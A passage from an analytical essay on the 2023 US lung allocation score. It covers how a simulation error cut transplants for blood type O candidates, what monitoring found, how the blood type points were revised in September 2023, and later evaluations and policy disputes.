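Simple arithmetic could have shown that the simulation's prediction was doubtful. The simulation gave 51 per cent of transplants to type O recipients, but only about half of donors have type O blood, so the prediction could come true only if virtually every type O lung went to a type O recipient. Just before the new score took effect, under rules that favoured matching blood types, 86 per cent of type O lungs went to type O recipients.

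When SRTR presented the first results in February 2021, someone asked how well the simulation predicted reality. According to OPTN's summary, staff replied that in an earlier study the numbers weren't perfect but the overall direction was right. This time, the simulation got the direction of the change in transplants wrong for every blood type.

### What monitoring found

The committee's monitoring plan included transplants by blood type. The first report came out on July 13, 2023, about four months after launch, and Swanner gives the figures.

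| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O candidates | 308 | 276 |
| Type O share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O recipients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

About half of the people waiting had type O blood in both periods. Transplants rose for every other blood type. Type O candidates were about as ill as others when they joined the list, but more urgently ill by the time of transplant. Hospitals also reported growing queues of type O patients. SRTR staff found the error in the simulation while investigating the gap between prediction and outcome. The program that allocates real lungs had always screened out incompatible donors correctly, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

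Estimates of how many transplants type O patients lost depend on the comparison. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the network put the shortfall at about 35 in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated that the error had probably led to 138 fewer transplants. The number of type O patients who received transplants fell by 32, but total transplants rose. If type O candidates had kept their 45.8 per cent share of the larger total, they would have received about 81 more in those three months.

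### Would comparing patients have exposed the fault?

Suppose type O lungs become available and two candidates differ only in blood type, one having type O and the other type A. The original score gives the type O candidate 0.455 points and the type A candidate 0.0455, so it ranks the type O candidate first and passes the obvious pairwise check.

Now suppose the type A candidate is sicker and has one more point for urgency. The original score ranks that candidate first, by 1.05 points to 0.455. Many people would agree with that ranking, and the committee dropped the old rule partly to allow it. Type O candidates were harmed because they lost many such comparisons, each of which could look fair. Ranking two patients doesn't show how often each will lose, just as ranking the states in Hungry Thirsty didn't show how long an agent would spend in each one.

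The committee looked at patients as well as attributes. In March 2021, it viewed whole ranked lists that included type O candidates and concluded that these candidates should have a small boost.

More specific questions about patients might still have helped. A designer could have asked how much sicker a type A candidate must be to go ahead of a type O candidate for type O lungs. The answers would have set both upper and lower limits on the blood type points, whereas the obvious check leaves them as loosely constrained as the delivery robot's vase penalty. The median type O recipient after launch had 1.25 points for urgency, almost three times the boost for type O. But to choose a fair number of blood type points, people would also need to know how many candidates of each type were competing for the same lungs.

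The most direct check would compare two national outcomes, such as type O candidates receiving 46 or 35 per cent of transplants when they make up half the waiting list. The committee could easily have chosen between these, but it needed a correct prediction of which one the score would produce.

Reordering real match lists could have given a rough prediction, because the lists already leave out incompatible candidates. In 2023, SRTR reordered past lists under each proposed score and assumed that the candidate at the same position would accept the lungs. Doing the same for type O donors in 2021 would probably have shown candidates with other blood types moving up.

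### The revised points

The committee considered 11 new scales for blood type. It rejected two that tied type O's points to the urgency of recent patients, because those points would have needed frequent updates. It also compared how far lungs would travel. A straight-line scale that gave type O the full 5 points would have raised the median distance to an estimated 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the scale the committee chose.

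The chosen scale divides each blood type's share of incompatible donors by type O's share, so that type O gets a rating of 1. It then applies a shallower curve, (25ˣ − 1)/24, to the rating x and multiplies the result by 5 as before.

| Blood type | Original points | Revised points |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

The weight is still 5, but type O's lead over type A grew from 0.41 points to 4.70. A type A candidate with one more point for urgency than a type O candidate would no longer rank first. A team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the options using an older version of the simulation with the blood type error corrected. The network's board approved the revision on September 22, 2023, and it took effect five days later, about six and a half months after launch.

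### Later evaluations

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared the period from launch to the revision with an equally long period afterwards, adjusting for urgency, height, sensitisation, expected survival and hospital. Type O candidates received transplants at 0.40 times the original type A rate before the revision and 0.52 times that rate after it, an increase of 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47 per cent).

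Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the revised points had applied from the start. Type O candidates would have received about 58 more transplants, and candidates with types A and B would have received 58 fewer. Type O deaths would have fallen by 4.6 and deaths among types A and B would have risen by 4.8, so the total would have stayed at about 105. They call this analysis exploratory because the supply of donors also changed over time.

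In unadjusted figures, type O candidates' death rate on the waiting list fell by about 32 per cent when the original score launched, even as their transplant rate fell by about 15 per cent. After the revision, their death rate stayed the same and their transplant rate rose by about 20 per cent, returning to roughly its level before the score was introduced.

The revision also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter candidates. A candidate 175 cm tall received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 cm tall before the revision and 1.42 times afterwards, even though the points for height hadn't changed. Lyden and colleagues point out that changing one attribute in a combined score changes the influence of all the others, sometimes in unexpected directions.

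Type O candidates still have the lowest transplant rate. Lyden and colleagues note that the designers never meant the score to equalise rates across blood types, since blood type can add at most 5 points, while urgency and survival can add 50. In October 2025, the committee compared the two years after the revision with two years under the old system. Transplant rates had risen for all blood types, but less for type O than for the others, and deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly for types O and B (OPTN, 2025).

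The network's board voted in November 2025 to change the score's points again, according to a public comment on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The aim was to reduce the number of lungs given out of ranked order. A study described in the trade magazine RT found that a recent amendment, which gives more weight to closeness to the donor, would lower the priority of patients who are hard to match, including those with blood type O. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, opposes the new policy and wants the network to complete clinical modelling that the group says was left out.
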